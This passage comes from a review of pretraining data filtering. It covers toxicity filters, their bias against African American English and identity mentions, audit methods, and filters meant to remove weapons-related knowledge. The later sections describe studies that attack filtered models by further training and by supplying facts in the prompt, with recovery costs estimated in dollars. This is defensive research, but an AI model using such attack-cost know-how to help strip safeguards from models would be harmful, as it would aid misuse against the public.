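Suppose one company is building a tutor for children and another is building a tool that helps moderators find abuse. Both start from C4 without its word list, so they can use Longpre and colleagues' results as a first estimate. Each company gives a weight to the three outcomes and calculates a score for each filter:

score = a × reduction in toxic output + b × change in question answering + c × change in recognition

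The tutor company sets *a* = 1, *b* = 5 and *c* = 1. It cares a lot about avoiding toxic output, but it considers a 1% loss in correct answers as bad as a 5% increase in toxic output. The moderation tool only returns labels, so its company sets *a* = 0, *b* = 1 and *c* = 5.

| Filter | Children's tutor | Moderation tool |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse | −5.7 | 8.7 |
| No filter | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.3 | −3.3 |
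| 0.9 | 4.6 | −5.2 |
| 0.7 | 16.2 | −9.2 |
| 0.5 | 23.2 | −11.0 |
| 0.3 | 33.4 | −28.7 |

For the tutor, 0.3 is the best of these options until *b* reaches about 14. At this threshold, scores fell by only 0.3% on academic questions, although they fell by 3.8% on questions drawn from Wikipedia. The model did badly when Welbl and colleagues kept only 22% of C4, so the company should be wary of filtering much more strictly.

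Filtering the training data won't make the tutor safe by itself. At a threshold of 0.3, the model still produced something toxic at least once in 25 attempts for 55% of toxic prompts, and some children will type abuse to see what happens. The company therefore also needs an output filter, and a separate detector for signs that a child is being bullied, because the tutor will be worse at recognising abuse. People should review the removed pages on subjects such as slavery and puberty and restore the good ones. If trial models show that the tutor understands pupils who write in African American English less well, the company should fix the training-data filter's detector or loosen its threshold.

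The moderation company should not filter for toxicity. The inverse filter scores best, but it improved recognition by only 1.4%, and labelled examples of abuse in later training may well help more. The company could sensibly start with the unfiltered corpus and try the inverse filter in a small trial. If the tool later has to write explanations to users, its toxic output will start to matter, and the company could mask toxic sentences during training instead of deleting them. The company still needs separate filters for home addresses and other private details.

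## Checking whose writing the filter removes: minority dialects and identity mentions

A filter that removes a small share of a corpus can remove a much larger share of one group's writing. Dodge and colleagues found that C4's word list removed 42% of the pages that software had classified as African American English (AAE), compared with 6.2% of the pages in White-aligned English, the kind associated with White Americans.

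People who label training examples for toxicity detectors often misread harmless African American English as offensive. Online abuse also frequently targets minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear in many comments that annotators rightly label as toxic. Detectors trained on these labels treat both the dialect and the words as signs of toxicity. Filters then remove harmless text by and about these groups, and models trained on the remaining text become worse at predicting such text.

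### How annotators misread African American English

African American English (AAE) has its own grammar. "He be driving" describes a habit, and "he running" leaves out a verb that other kinds of English require. Some everyday AAE phrases also sound rude to outsiders. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "I saw his ass yesterday", which AAE speakers understand as a neutral remark. The toxicity classifier Perspective gave it a score of 95%, compared with 6% for "I saw him yesterday".

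The researchers examined two widely used sets of tweets labelled by crowdworkers. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a classifier that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor published in 2016. The classifier was trained on 60 million tweets with known locations, combined with US census data, and gives the probability that a text is in AAE, White-aligned English, Hispanic-aligned English or another variety. A tweet's AAE probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in one dataset and 0.35 with the label "abusive" in the other.

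The correlations do not prove that the annotators were wrong, since the AAE tweets in these collections could have been more offensive than the rest. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets. One group of workers saw only the text, another also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and a third was told to consider the author's likely race. Workers who saw only the text judged that an AAE tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of cases. This fell to 33.1% among those shown the dialect and 30.1% among those told to consider race.

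The extra information evidently changed the labels, though some workers may have changed their answers only to avoid seeming prejudiced. Three-quarters of the workers were White, so a different group might also have given different labels without the extra information.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A filter trained on their labels would tend to remove harmless text by Black writers and keep anti-Black abuse.

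### What detectors learn from the labels

Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on each dataset and calculated its false-positive rate by dialect. One classifier labelled as offensive 46.3% of the AAE tweets that annotators had not called offensive, compared with 9.0% of such tweets in White-aligned English. The other classifier predicted abuse, and its false-positive rates were 26.0% for AAE and 4.5% for White-aligned English.

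Overall accuracy would have hidden the problem, because the classifier with the 46.3% false-positive rate was more accurate on AAE (94.3%) than on White-aligned English (87.5%). Annotators had probably labelled most of the AAE tweets offensive, so a classifier that marked nearly all of them offensive would usually match the labels. The false-positive rates also depend on the crowdworkers' labels being correct. If many of the AAE tweets labelled offensive were harmless, the true false-positive rate was higher.

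The same classifier also marked a higher share of tweets by Black authors (20.0%) than by White authors (13.5%) in a collection where authors had reported their own race. This comparison avoids errors in estimating dialect, but it relies on the assumption that both groups write offensive tweets equally often.

Identity mentions cause a related problem, even when the labels are right. Suppose that 10% of the comments in a training set are toxic, and that "gay" appears in 3% of the toxic comments and 0.5% of the harmless ones. Bayes' rule gives the share of comments containing the word that are toxic:

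P(toxic | word) = P(word | toxic) × P(toxic) ÷ P(word)

Here, the chance that a text containing the word is toxic is 0.003 ÷ 0.0075, or 40%. In a web corpus where only 0.6% of pages are toxic, the same word frequencies would give about 3.5%. A detector that has learned the 40% figure will therefore greatly overestimate the toxicity of ordinary web pages that contain the word.

Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, measured how strongly a classifier relied on individual words. The classifier marked as toxic 10.2% of harmless tweets that mentioned a minority identity and 64.7% of those that contained a swear word. They also found that Perspective flagged "I identify as a black gay woman" but not "I identify as a straight white man" or "Adolf Hitler is a great person".

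The direction of the error can vary between dialects and detectors. *Not Safe for All* (2026) describes tests of safety filters for image generators on prompts translated into several dialects. One filter's false-positive rate was 15.6% for standard American English, 32.4% for AAE and 43.8% for Chicano English, but only about 8% for Jamaican English. Another filter missed more of the toxic prompts when they were in dialect. These prompts are much shorter than web pages, so the exact rates will not transfer. Still, a developer cannot test a filter on one minority dialect and assume that it will treat the others the same way.

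### What C4's word list removed

Dodge and colleagues used the same dialect classifier as Sap and colleagues to label each page with its most likely dialect. The word list removed 42% of pages labelled AAE and 32% of pages labelled Hispanic-aligned English. After filtering, C4 was 97.8% White-aligned English, 0.09% Hispanic-aligned English and 0.07% AAE.

For identity mentions, they compared how often a mention and removal occurred together with how often they would do so by chance:

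PMI = log [P(mention and removal) ÷ (P(mention) × P(removal))]

This measure, pointwise mutual information, is zero if the filter removes pages with the mention at the average rate, and positive if it removes them more often. Among the 22 kinds of identity mention the researchers checked, words for sexual orientation had the strongest link with removal. They then read a sample of removed pages. Of those mentioning "gay", 36% were neither offensive nor sexual, and for "lesbian" the figure was 22%. Several of these discussed same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the sampled pages contained the kind of material the list was meant to catch, but a developer could have kept the others by checking context.

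The 42% figure may be inaccurate because the dialect classifier is not very reliable on web pages. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native AAE speakers trained in linguistics to check C4 texts that the classifier had labelled as AAE. The speakers found identifiable AAE features in 44.7% of the texts the classifier gave a probability of 0.5 to 0.6. Among texts given 0.9 or above, they found such features in only 23.0%. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

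The figure therefore describes pages with vocabulary that the classifier associates with AAE, and the rate for actual AAE could be different. Song lyrics contain many of the listed words, which may have raised the figure. But Deas and colleagues also used a separate tool to search the pages for 17 grammatical constructions, such as the missing verb in "he running". All 17 became less frequent after filtering, and the missing verb fell from the most common construction to a much lower rank. The filter therefore probably affected more than lyrics and lists of names.

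### How much African American English is left, and who wrote it

Deas and colleagues looked for AAE in 12 public corpora, again using the dialect classifier. The share ranged from 0.007% of documents in the original RedPajama corpus to 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered collection intended for further processing. Dolma had 0.12%. In FineWeb-Edu, which they included as a comparison because it keeps only educational pages, the share was 0.0009%. The true shares are probably lower, since the annotators confirmed fewer than half of the texts they checked.

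Much of this text also gives a poor picture of how people speak. The annotators thought that 51% of the C4 texts that did have AAE features were probably not written by native speakers. Most of those seemed to be machine-generated. Others came from company accounts imitating AAE to sell things, as in "Ball out by clicking the link below." About 12% of the C4 documents classified as AAE shared a run of at least eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics. Lyrics are part of Black culture, but a model that learns AAE largely from them may misunderstand an AAE speaker asking about a medical bill.

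Word lists are only one reason for the shortage. The researchers tested 16 automated filters, including language, toxicity and quality filters, on RedPajama-v2. Thirteen gave AAE pages lower scores than pages in White-aligned English, making them more likely to be removed. For this test, the researchers selected pages with a classifier probability of at least 0.8. Annotators had confirmed AAE features in fewer than a third of C4 texts in that range, so some of the difference may come from lyrics and keyword lists.

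Deas and colleagues also tested the filters on text from known sources. Eleven of the 16 filters favoured transcripts of natural African American English (AAE) conversation over lyrics and tweets, which is encouraging, but few such transcripts are available online. The researchers suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters. If so, a developer who fixes the toxicity filter will still have very little natural AAE unless they also look for better sources.

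The language filter is also worth checking. Developers building an English corpus normally discard pages in other languages, and *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) cites evidence that widely used language classifiers are more likely to misclassify African American English as non-English. Pages discarded at that stage never reach the toxicity filter, so an audit of the toxicity filter alone would miss them.

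### Mentions of women and men

Stranisci and Hardmeier studied the people mentioned in Common Crawl pages by matching names to a database of 10.8 million people with recorded gender and origin. Their "post-colonial" group includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows the percentage of mentions that each filter removed.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
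|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| List of slurs | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Perspective, threshold 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Dolma's fastText classifier | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| Quality filter based on OpenWebText | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

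Both word lists removed more mentions of women than of men. So did Dolma's classifier and profanity-check, a small classifier that the makers of the Pile used. Perspective showed almost no gap, but at this strict cut-off it removed so few mentions that a large gap was hardly possible. Its results could differ at a lower cut-off.

Part of the gap comes from pornography. "Pornographic actor" was the occupation that filters most often removed for Western women, although it was not among the most common occupations in the unfiltered data. A developer may want to remove such pages, but would still need to check whether the filter also removes pages about other women, such as actors whose biographies mention a nude scene.

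The quality filters, which select pages that resemble Wikipedia or OpenWebText (pages linked from Reddit), had the opposite effect and removed more mentions of men. Men made up about 79% of all mentions before filtering, partly because the database itself contains more men. The quality filters also removed far more text than any toxicity filter, so they may well have the larger effect on who appears in the corpus. They are poor substitutes for a harm filter, because the one based on Wikipedia kept over 90% of the sentences that the other filters had marked as harmful.

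### Flag rates for transgender people and world regions

The June 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues covers a wider range of groups. It found the following flag rates, in per cent, for sentences mentioning transgender and cisgender people, and women and men.

| Detector | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| List of slurs | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
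| Dolma's fastText classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 |

The researchers calculated these rates only among sentences that at least one of four filters had already flagged, so the figures do not mean that C4's list would delete three-quarters of all sentences about transgender people. Calculating rates this way can even reverse which group appears more affected. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 sentences about each of two groups, A and B. The filters flag 100 sentences about group A, and the word list flags 60 of those (60%). They flag 1,000 about group B, and the word list flags 400 of those (40%). Group B has the lower rate even though the list flagged more than six times as many of its sentences.

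The table does show that, among flagged sentences, sexual words are more often involved when the sentence mentions a transgender person. Some of these sentences may be pornography or advertising, but others are clearly worth keeping. For example, annotators wanted to keep one sentence that automated systems had flagged, in which a reviewer described a drag queen character as a likely stand-in for the activist Sylvia Rivera.

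The most striking result is for sentences mentioning Central America. C4's word list flagged 99.3% of them, Qwen3Guard 98.7% and Llama Guard 95.9%, while Dolma's classifier flagged only 8.1%. Llama Guard flagged 6.5% of sentences mentioning Western Europe. Stranisci and colleagues interpret this as bias against Central Americans, but such a uniform result could also come from one adult advertisement copied across many pages.

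The region analysis used just 9,975 sentences for 17 regions and included any region with at least 50 sentences. The confidence intervals also treat every sentence as independent, so 200 copies of one advertisement would count as 200 separate observations. Before relying on the result, someone should count the distinct pages and websites the sentences came from, remove duplicates and recalculate the rate, this time among all sentences that mention the region.

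### How filtering changes the model

When a filter removes more of a group's text, a model trained on the remaining data should predict that group's text worse. Welbl and colleagues tested this with models they had trained on C4 filtered at different Perspective thresholds. Perspective gave toxicity scores above 0.5 to 27.9% of tweets in African American English (AAE) and 15.4% of those in White-aligned English.

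Even without the Perspective filter, the model had a loss of 5.53 on AAE tweets and 4.77 on White-aligned tweets (perplexities of about 252 and 118). The shortage of AAE in C4 probably explains part of this gap, which filtering widened.

The pattern was similar for text about different groups. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more for sentences about women. Among ethnic groups, the unfiltered model did best on text about Hispanic Americans, but filtering raised the loss most on that text. Filtering can therefore create gaps between groups as well as widen existing ones.

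The researchers also used tweets as prompts and checked the models' continuations. In the table, the Perspective columns give the chance that a prompt produces at least one toxic output, and the human columns give the average toxicity rating, from 0 to 1.

| Model | AAE prompts, Perspective | White-aligned prompts, Perspective | AAE prompts, human | White-aligned prompts, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
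| No Perspective filter | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Threshold 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Perspective scored both models' replies to African American English (AAE) as more toxic, but human raters saw no clear difference between the dialects. Perspective may have scored harmless AAE in the replies as toxic. However, the human test was too small to rule out a modest gap, with 100 samples for each combination of model and dialect and standard errors as high as 0.04.

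Identity words distort the measurements in the same way. On another set of prompts, the word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of the unfiltered model's outputs and in 4.1% of those that Perspective scored above 0.5. For the strictly filtered model, it appeared in 30.2% of the outputs scored above 0.5. One of the researchers read 50 outputs and judged 32% harmless, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. As filtering removes obvious abuse, false alarms make up more of what Perspective still flags, and lowering the score further may only teach the model to avoid the word "gay".

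### Why a small change in loss can hide a large bias

Loss is an imperfect test of fairness. Welbl and colleagues prove this for output filters. Suppose the filter accepts a text *x* with probability c(x), which is never below some small number ε. The filtered system then produces *x* with probability:

p′(x) = p(x) × c(x) ÷ Z

Here p(x) is the original probability and *Z* is the overall chance of acceptance, which is at most 1. Since c(x) is at least ε, p′(x) is at least p(x) × ε. Taking logarithms and dividing by the number of tokens, *n*, gives:

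increase in loss per token ≤ −(ln ε) ÷ n

Suppose a filter accepts texts about female actors only once in 100 million attempts. The system would almost never write about female actors, yet the loss on a 100-token text would rise by at most 18.4 ÷ 100, or about 0.18 per token, which looks minor. The proof does not cover filtering of training data, but the researchers warn that similar problems can arise there. A large difference in loss between groups is good evidence of bias, but developers should also check what the model writes, because a small difference is weak evidence of fairness.

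### Evidence from other ways of reducing toxicity

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found even larger effects, but they detoxified an already trained model, GPT-2, rather than filtering a pretraining corpus. They tested four methods: training the model further on non-toxic comments, steering its output in two different ways, and generating ten outputs and keeping the least toxic. The further training is the closest of these to corpus filtering.

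They tested the models on harmless AAE tweets, versions of the same tweets in White-aligned English, and harmless tweets with identity mentions. Further training and both steering methods raised perplexity most on the AAE tweets and the tweets with identity mentions. With the steering method PPLM, for example, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on the White-aligned English tweets and 4.3 on the tweets with identity mentions.

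The study's most striking result is that perplexity was almost 400 times as high on AAE as on White-aligned English under one steering method, GeDi, at high strength. Before any steering, the ratio was already about three. The larger ratio shows what extreme steering can do, so it does not indicate how large an effect a corpus filter would have.

Crowdworkers also compared the models' continuations with those of the original GPT-2. The altered models strayed from the topic more often after AAE prompts than after White-aligned ones. After AAE prompts, workers preferred GeDi's output for staying on topic only half as often. Training on news-site comments and testing on tweets probably caused some of the general loss of quality, but that does not easily explain why quality fell more after AAE prompts.

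Xu and colleagues point out that AAE speakers may have to switch to White-aligned English to get a useful answer. They also mention Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

### An audit by dialect and identity

A developer can check for these problems before training a large model. The check requires texts that people have labelled as harmful or harmless, because a higher removal rate alone does not show that a filter is wrong.

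1. Collect AAE from known speakers, such as transcripts of recorded conversations, and from the corpus itself. Use a dialect classifier only to find candidates, and have native speakers confirm them.
2. Ask people who know the dialect to label each text under the written guide, without seeing the detector's score.
3. Run the texts through every stage of the pipeline, including the language and quality filters, and record where each one drops out.
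4. For each group, calculate the false-positive rate and the share of harmful texts that the filter misses.
5. Repeat the test with matched texts: the same message in two dialects, and the same sentence with different identity words.
6. Count the distinct pages and websites behind each result, remove duplicates and read some of the deleted pages.

The next table shows invented results for a toxicity filter, with 1,000 harmless and 200 harmful pages in each group. The comparison group consists of pages in White-aligned English without identity mentions.

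| Group | Harmless pages removed | False-positive rate | 95% interval | Harmful pages missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 20 | 2.0% | 1.1–2.9% | 30 (15%) |
| AAE | 90 | 9.0% | 7.2–10.8% | 24 (12%) |
| Mentions "gay" or "lesbian" | 60 | 6.0% | 4.5–7.5% | 22 (11%) |
| Mentions "Muslim" | 26 | 2.6% | 1.6–3.6% | 50 (25%) |

The intervals come from the usual approximation for a rate *p* measured on *n* pages:

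p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The filter removes harmless AAE pages 4.5 times as often as harmless pages in the comparison group, a difference far too large to be due to chance. It also removes a disproportionate share of harmless pages that mention "gay" or "lesbian". For pages mentioning "Muslim", the false-positive rate is close to normal, but the filter misses a quarter of the harmful pages, possibly because it fails to recognise politely worded propaganda against Muslims. An audit that measured only false positives would not detect this.

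An overall false-positive rate would hide these differences. If African American English accounts for 0.1% of the harmless pages and has a false-positive rate of 9%, while everything else has a rate of 2.0%, the rate for the whole corpus is 2.007%.

Losses also accumulate over the pipeline. Suppose the language filter removes 5% of harmless AAE pages, the quality filter removes 30% of the remainder, and the toxicity filter removes 9% of what is left. Then 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.91, or 61%, of the pages survive. If the rates for White-aligned English are 0.5%, 20% and 2%, 78% survive. Making the toxicity filter fair, so that it removes 2% from both groups, would raise the AAE figure only to about 65%.

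Few developers seem to publish tests of this kind. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite Dolma as a notable exception because its developers tested their toxicity classifier on different English dialects.

### Relabelling the training examples

If the labels caused the bias, correcting them is the most direct remedy. Zhou and colleagues tested this on a dataset of 86,000 tweets. They used GPT-3 to translate tweets labelled as toxic from African American English into White-aligned English, so that "Retweet if you fuck with this" became "Retweet if you like this". If classifiers judged a translation harmless, the researchers relabelled the original tweet as harmless.

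This changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 AAE tweets marked as toxic. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% on average. The team then compared a classifier trained on the new labels with two automatic ways of reducing bias. One trains the classifier to rely less on dialect, and the other trains it only on the third of the examples that are hardest for a model.

| Method | False-positive rate on AAE | Tweets flagged, Black authors | Tweets flagged, White authors | Ratio |
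|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% | 1.74 |
| Training to ignore dialect | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% | 1.67 |
| Hardest third of examples | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% | 1.84 |
| Relabelled examples | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 1.53 |

Relabelling did best on both measures and lowered the classifier's F1 score only from 92.3 to 91.6. That loss is hard to interpret because the test labels contain the same bias. Training on the hardest examples lowered the false-positive rate on AAE but worsened the ratio between Black and White authors, which is a good reason to measure both.

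A substantial gap remained after relabelling. Zhou and colleagues warn against using their GPT-3 translations in real systems, because the model was probably trained on few varieties of AAE and could add toxicity. They recommend translations written by people, and annotators who speak AAE or know it well. For developers who cannot relabel a whole dataset, Sap and colleagues' experiment suggests that telling annotators a text's likely dialect is a simpler first step.

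### Separate thresholds

A developer can also keep the detector and change the threshold for each dialect until the false-positive rates match:

P(removed | harmless, AAE) = P(removed | harmless, White-aligned English)

This is a version of equality of opportunity, the fairness criterion Sap and colleagues use to argue that their classifiers discriminate. In the invented audit, the developer might raise the threshold for AAE from 0.5 to 0.8 and lower the false-positive rate on AAE text from 9% to 2%.

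Separate thresholds need no retraining, but they have two serious drawbacks. A higher threshold lets through more harmful AAE pages, perhaps 30% instead of 12%, and some of that abuse will target Black people. The pipeline also has to identify the dialect of every page, and the usual classifier does this badly on web text. The pipeline would therefore apply the lenient threshold to many pages of lyrics and keywords, and the strict one to AAE that the classifier failed to recognise. The approach seems to be untested on a pretraining corpus, so a developer should try it on labelled pages first. It makes more sense where the source already identifies the dialect, as with a collection of interview transcripts.

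For identity mentions, sending flagged pages to a better detector that takes context into account is probably safer than raising the threshold. Flagged pages that mention "gay" include a lot of real abuse as well as many false alarms, and the second detector can tell some of them apart.

### Review by the people affected

Deas and colleagues recommend involving speakers of African American English (AAE) in choosing sources and designing filters, and Stranisci and colleagues make a similar recommendation for other groups when filters remove text that mentions them. People from these groups can recognise a reclaimed slur or a company's imitation of AAE that an outside annotator might misjudge.

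Reviewers from the same community will not always agree. The three AAE speakers in *Data Caricatures* agreed well on whether a text had AAE features (kappa 0.75). They agreed much less on whether a text was appropriate for a model to generate (kappa 0.19), and no better than chance on whether it reinforced stereotypes. A developer should therefore recruit more than two or three reviewers and record disagreements instead of treating one person's answer as the community's view.

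Reviewers also need a say in what text the developer adds. Collecting more AAE without the speakers' consent can invade their privacy, and adding more lyrics or imitation AAE would only strengthen a caricature. Understanding a dialect is also different from writing in it. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in White-aligned English, so a developer should not assume that users who write in AAE want the model to imitate them.

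A better corpus can still lead to a biased assistant if later training penalises the dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that reward models, which score responses during post-training, often rate AAE texts lower and are about 4% less accurate on them on average. Developers can check for this by reusing the matched texts from the corpus audit. If a reward model scores the same helpful answer lower in AAE, post-training needs correcting too.

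## Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Filters for dangerous knowledge are meant to keep a model from learning certain facts or skills, such as those that would help someone make a biological weapon, whereas toxicity filters are meant to change how a model writes. Much of the text that a dangerous-knowledge filter has to remove is respectable science, so it can't be identified by its tone or its author's intent.

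Some harmless science is also closely related to the dangerous knowledge being filtered out. Research on how viruses infect cells is useful to vaccine developers, and a model trained on none of it will be a poor biology tutor. The model's developer therefore wants to remove the dangerous knowledge without removing the harmless science related to it.

Several teams have shown that filtering can produce such a gap. They disagree about how long the gap lasts when others train the model further, as anyone can with an open-weight model.

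### Measuring what a model doesn't know

Researchers usually test for dangerous knowledge with an exam. WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions, covers facts that are harmless in themselves but that a person with dangerous knowledge would be likely to know. The questions have four options, so a model that guesses gets about 25%. The useful figure is how much of the score above guessing survives the filter:

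share of ability left = (filtered score − chance) ÷ (unfiltered score − chance)

Such exams can badly overstate a model's knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on WMDP's biology questions. They therefore made two harder versions. One has 868 questions and leaves out any that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other has 1,076 questions and presents each option separately, and the researchers check which one the model assigns the highest probability.

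### The Deep Ignorance models

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without the word-list and classifier filters described earlier. The filtered models were trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, so filtering did not reduce the amount of training.

The filtered models did no better than chance on the version without listed options. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes text on the unwanted subject. Filtering had only minor effects on general ability, and the researchers saw no apparent net loss across tests of common sense, reading comprehension and 53 academic subjects outside biology.

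The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on scientific papers about the unwanted topics. Earlier safeguards added after pretraining had usually failed within a few hundred steps of such training, but the filtered models still resisted it after 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. When the training used Wikipedia text instead, the filtered models learned nothing about the removed subject, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. This durability is useful because many organisations adapt open models to their own documents without intending to remove a safeguard.

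Filtering offered little protection when the prompt supplied the missing facts. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and included the relevant abstract in each prompt. The filtered models answered well because they could still read and reason about biology. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstract in this way, but every combination of defences failed when the researchers both trained the model further and gave it the abstract.

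This weakness matters more now that models routinely search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could find the passage too, so the model may add little. This is less reassuring if understanding the passage is harder than finding it. The same behaviour can be useful to a company that runs its own model, which could keep the sensitive papers in a separate database and let the model consult them only for trusted users.

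Adding false information did not clearly improve on filtering alone. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers to include errors and mixed these versions into the last phase of training, but this often raised the filtered models' scores. One possible reason is that biology-like text made the models better at guessing the answers.

### Why knowledge may be easier to remove than toxicity

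The durability of these results is surprising given the work on toxicity. *Safety Pretraining* filtered and rewrote harmful text in general, but when O'Brien and colleagues attacked the resulting models, they found them not consistently harder to retrain for harm than unfiltered ones.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can durably remove knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not propensities, such as a readiness to insult people or go along with harmful requests. If this is right, the argument for keeping some toxic text so that the model learns what to avoid does not extend to weapons science. They offer this as a hypothesis, and the two sets of models differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to test it properly.

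### Anthropic's comparison of detectors

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments at Anthropic on filtering out a wider range of text, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers tried six ways to detect such text, from matching a list of names to asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to apply a written policy.

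One of the six uses two language models. The researchers train a "canary" model on harmful documents and compare its loss on a new document *d* with that of an ordinary model:

score = loss of ordinary model on d − loss of canary model on d

A high score means that the canary finds the document much easier to predict, which suggests that it resembles the harmful ones.

The researchers had no labelled documents, so they generated some with Claude, using its answers to WMDP questions as harmful examples and its answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions as harmless ones. When tested on these examples, the prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, with an F1 of 0.96. A much smaller model, trained on labelled examples, scored 0.94. Claude was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the researchers used the small model for the first pass and tested whether a second check by Claude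 improved the result.

Filtering with the small classifier alone lowered models' scores on the weapons questions, but with the two-step filter, scores were slightly higher than with no filter at all. The F1 scores had not predicted this. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web documents differed too much from the generated ones, and that a short written prompt cannot capture a subtle definition of harm. Any harmful documents that Claude wrongly cleared also went back into the corpus.

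Filtering with the small classifier alone reduced accuracy on the weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model kept about two-thirds of its above-chance accuracy. Scores on general knowledge, science, code and prose did not drop significantly, although the mathematics results were noisy. Chen and colleagues drew the filtered corpus from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of examples, which avoids one of the problems with the toxicity studies.

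The effect is modest, but the test had little room to show a larger one because the unfiltered model knew little to begin with, scoring less than nine points above guessing. Stricter thresholds were available, but natural science was the first subject to suffer when the filter became too aggressive. The researchers did not test whether further training could restore the lost knowledge.

### Protein models of different sizes

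In October 2026, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere tested this on a different kind of model in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models that read proteins as strings of letters, one for each amino acid, and learn by filling in hidden letters. Biologists use such models to predict, for instance, how a mutation will affect a protein.

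The models had between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. For each size, the researchers trained one model on the full dataset and others on filtered versions. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11% of the entries. The widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8%.

Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, and this loss grew with model size, but it barely affected predictions for other proteins. The mutation test measured how well a model's ranking of mutations correlated with laboratory measurements. For viral proteins, filtering lowered this correlation by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and by 0.124 at 3 billion, with no significant loss in smaller models. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, compared with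 99% as much on other proteins. Rathi and Radford had found the same trend with medical text.

Stricter filtering also worked better, with diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, removing 42 times as many entries made the damage to viral prediction about 1.6 times as large. The stricter filter's advantage grew with model size.

The effect was very uneven across virus families, so a developer who saw only these averages might wrongly believe that the filter had covered all viruses about equally. In the largest model, a single family accounted for over three-quarters of the lost ability to predict viral proteins. It was also the only family for which the researchers could be confident of any loss on the mutation test.

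Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the removed proteins. The table shows how much computation the models needed to match an unfiltered model of the same size at predicting one broad group of viral proteins. An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, and the costs are based on a price of $4 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip.

| Parameters | Computation to recover | Approximate cost |
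|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 exaFLOPs | under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $47–79 |

Recovery on the mutation test took less. It came at a small price, since the retrained models became slightly worse at other proteins.

The researchers trained only one model of each kind, and for fewer steps than the design's original developers used. The damage from filtering was still growing when training stopped, so it might be greater in a fully trained model. The tests measure skill at prediction, and nobody has yet worked out how such scores relate to the risk of harm.

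### Why one filter looks durable and the other doesn't

Much of the conflict comes from the different standards the two groups used. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filter with other safeguards, which fail after far less training, and by that standard it did extremely well. Maiwald and colleagues asked how much an attacker would have to pay. They estimated that a full attack on O'Brien and colleagues' model would cost about $50, and interpreted 10,000 steps as roughly the amount of training needed to recover the lost ability.

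A rough calculation supports them. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the longest attack in the Deep Ignorance experiments used:

6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 12.6 exaFLOPs

By this measure, the language model's attackers stopped slightly before the point where the 3-billion-parameter protein model fully recovered, so the language model may have been no more durable than the protein model.

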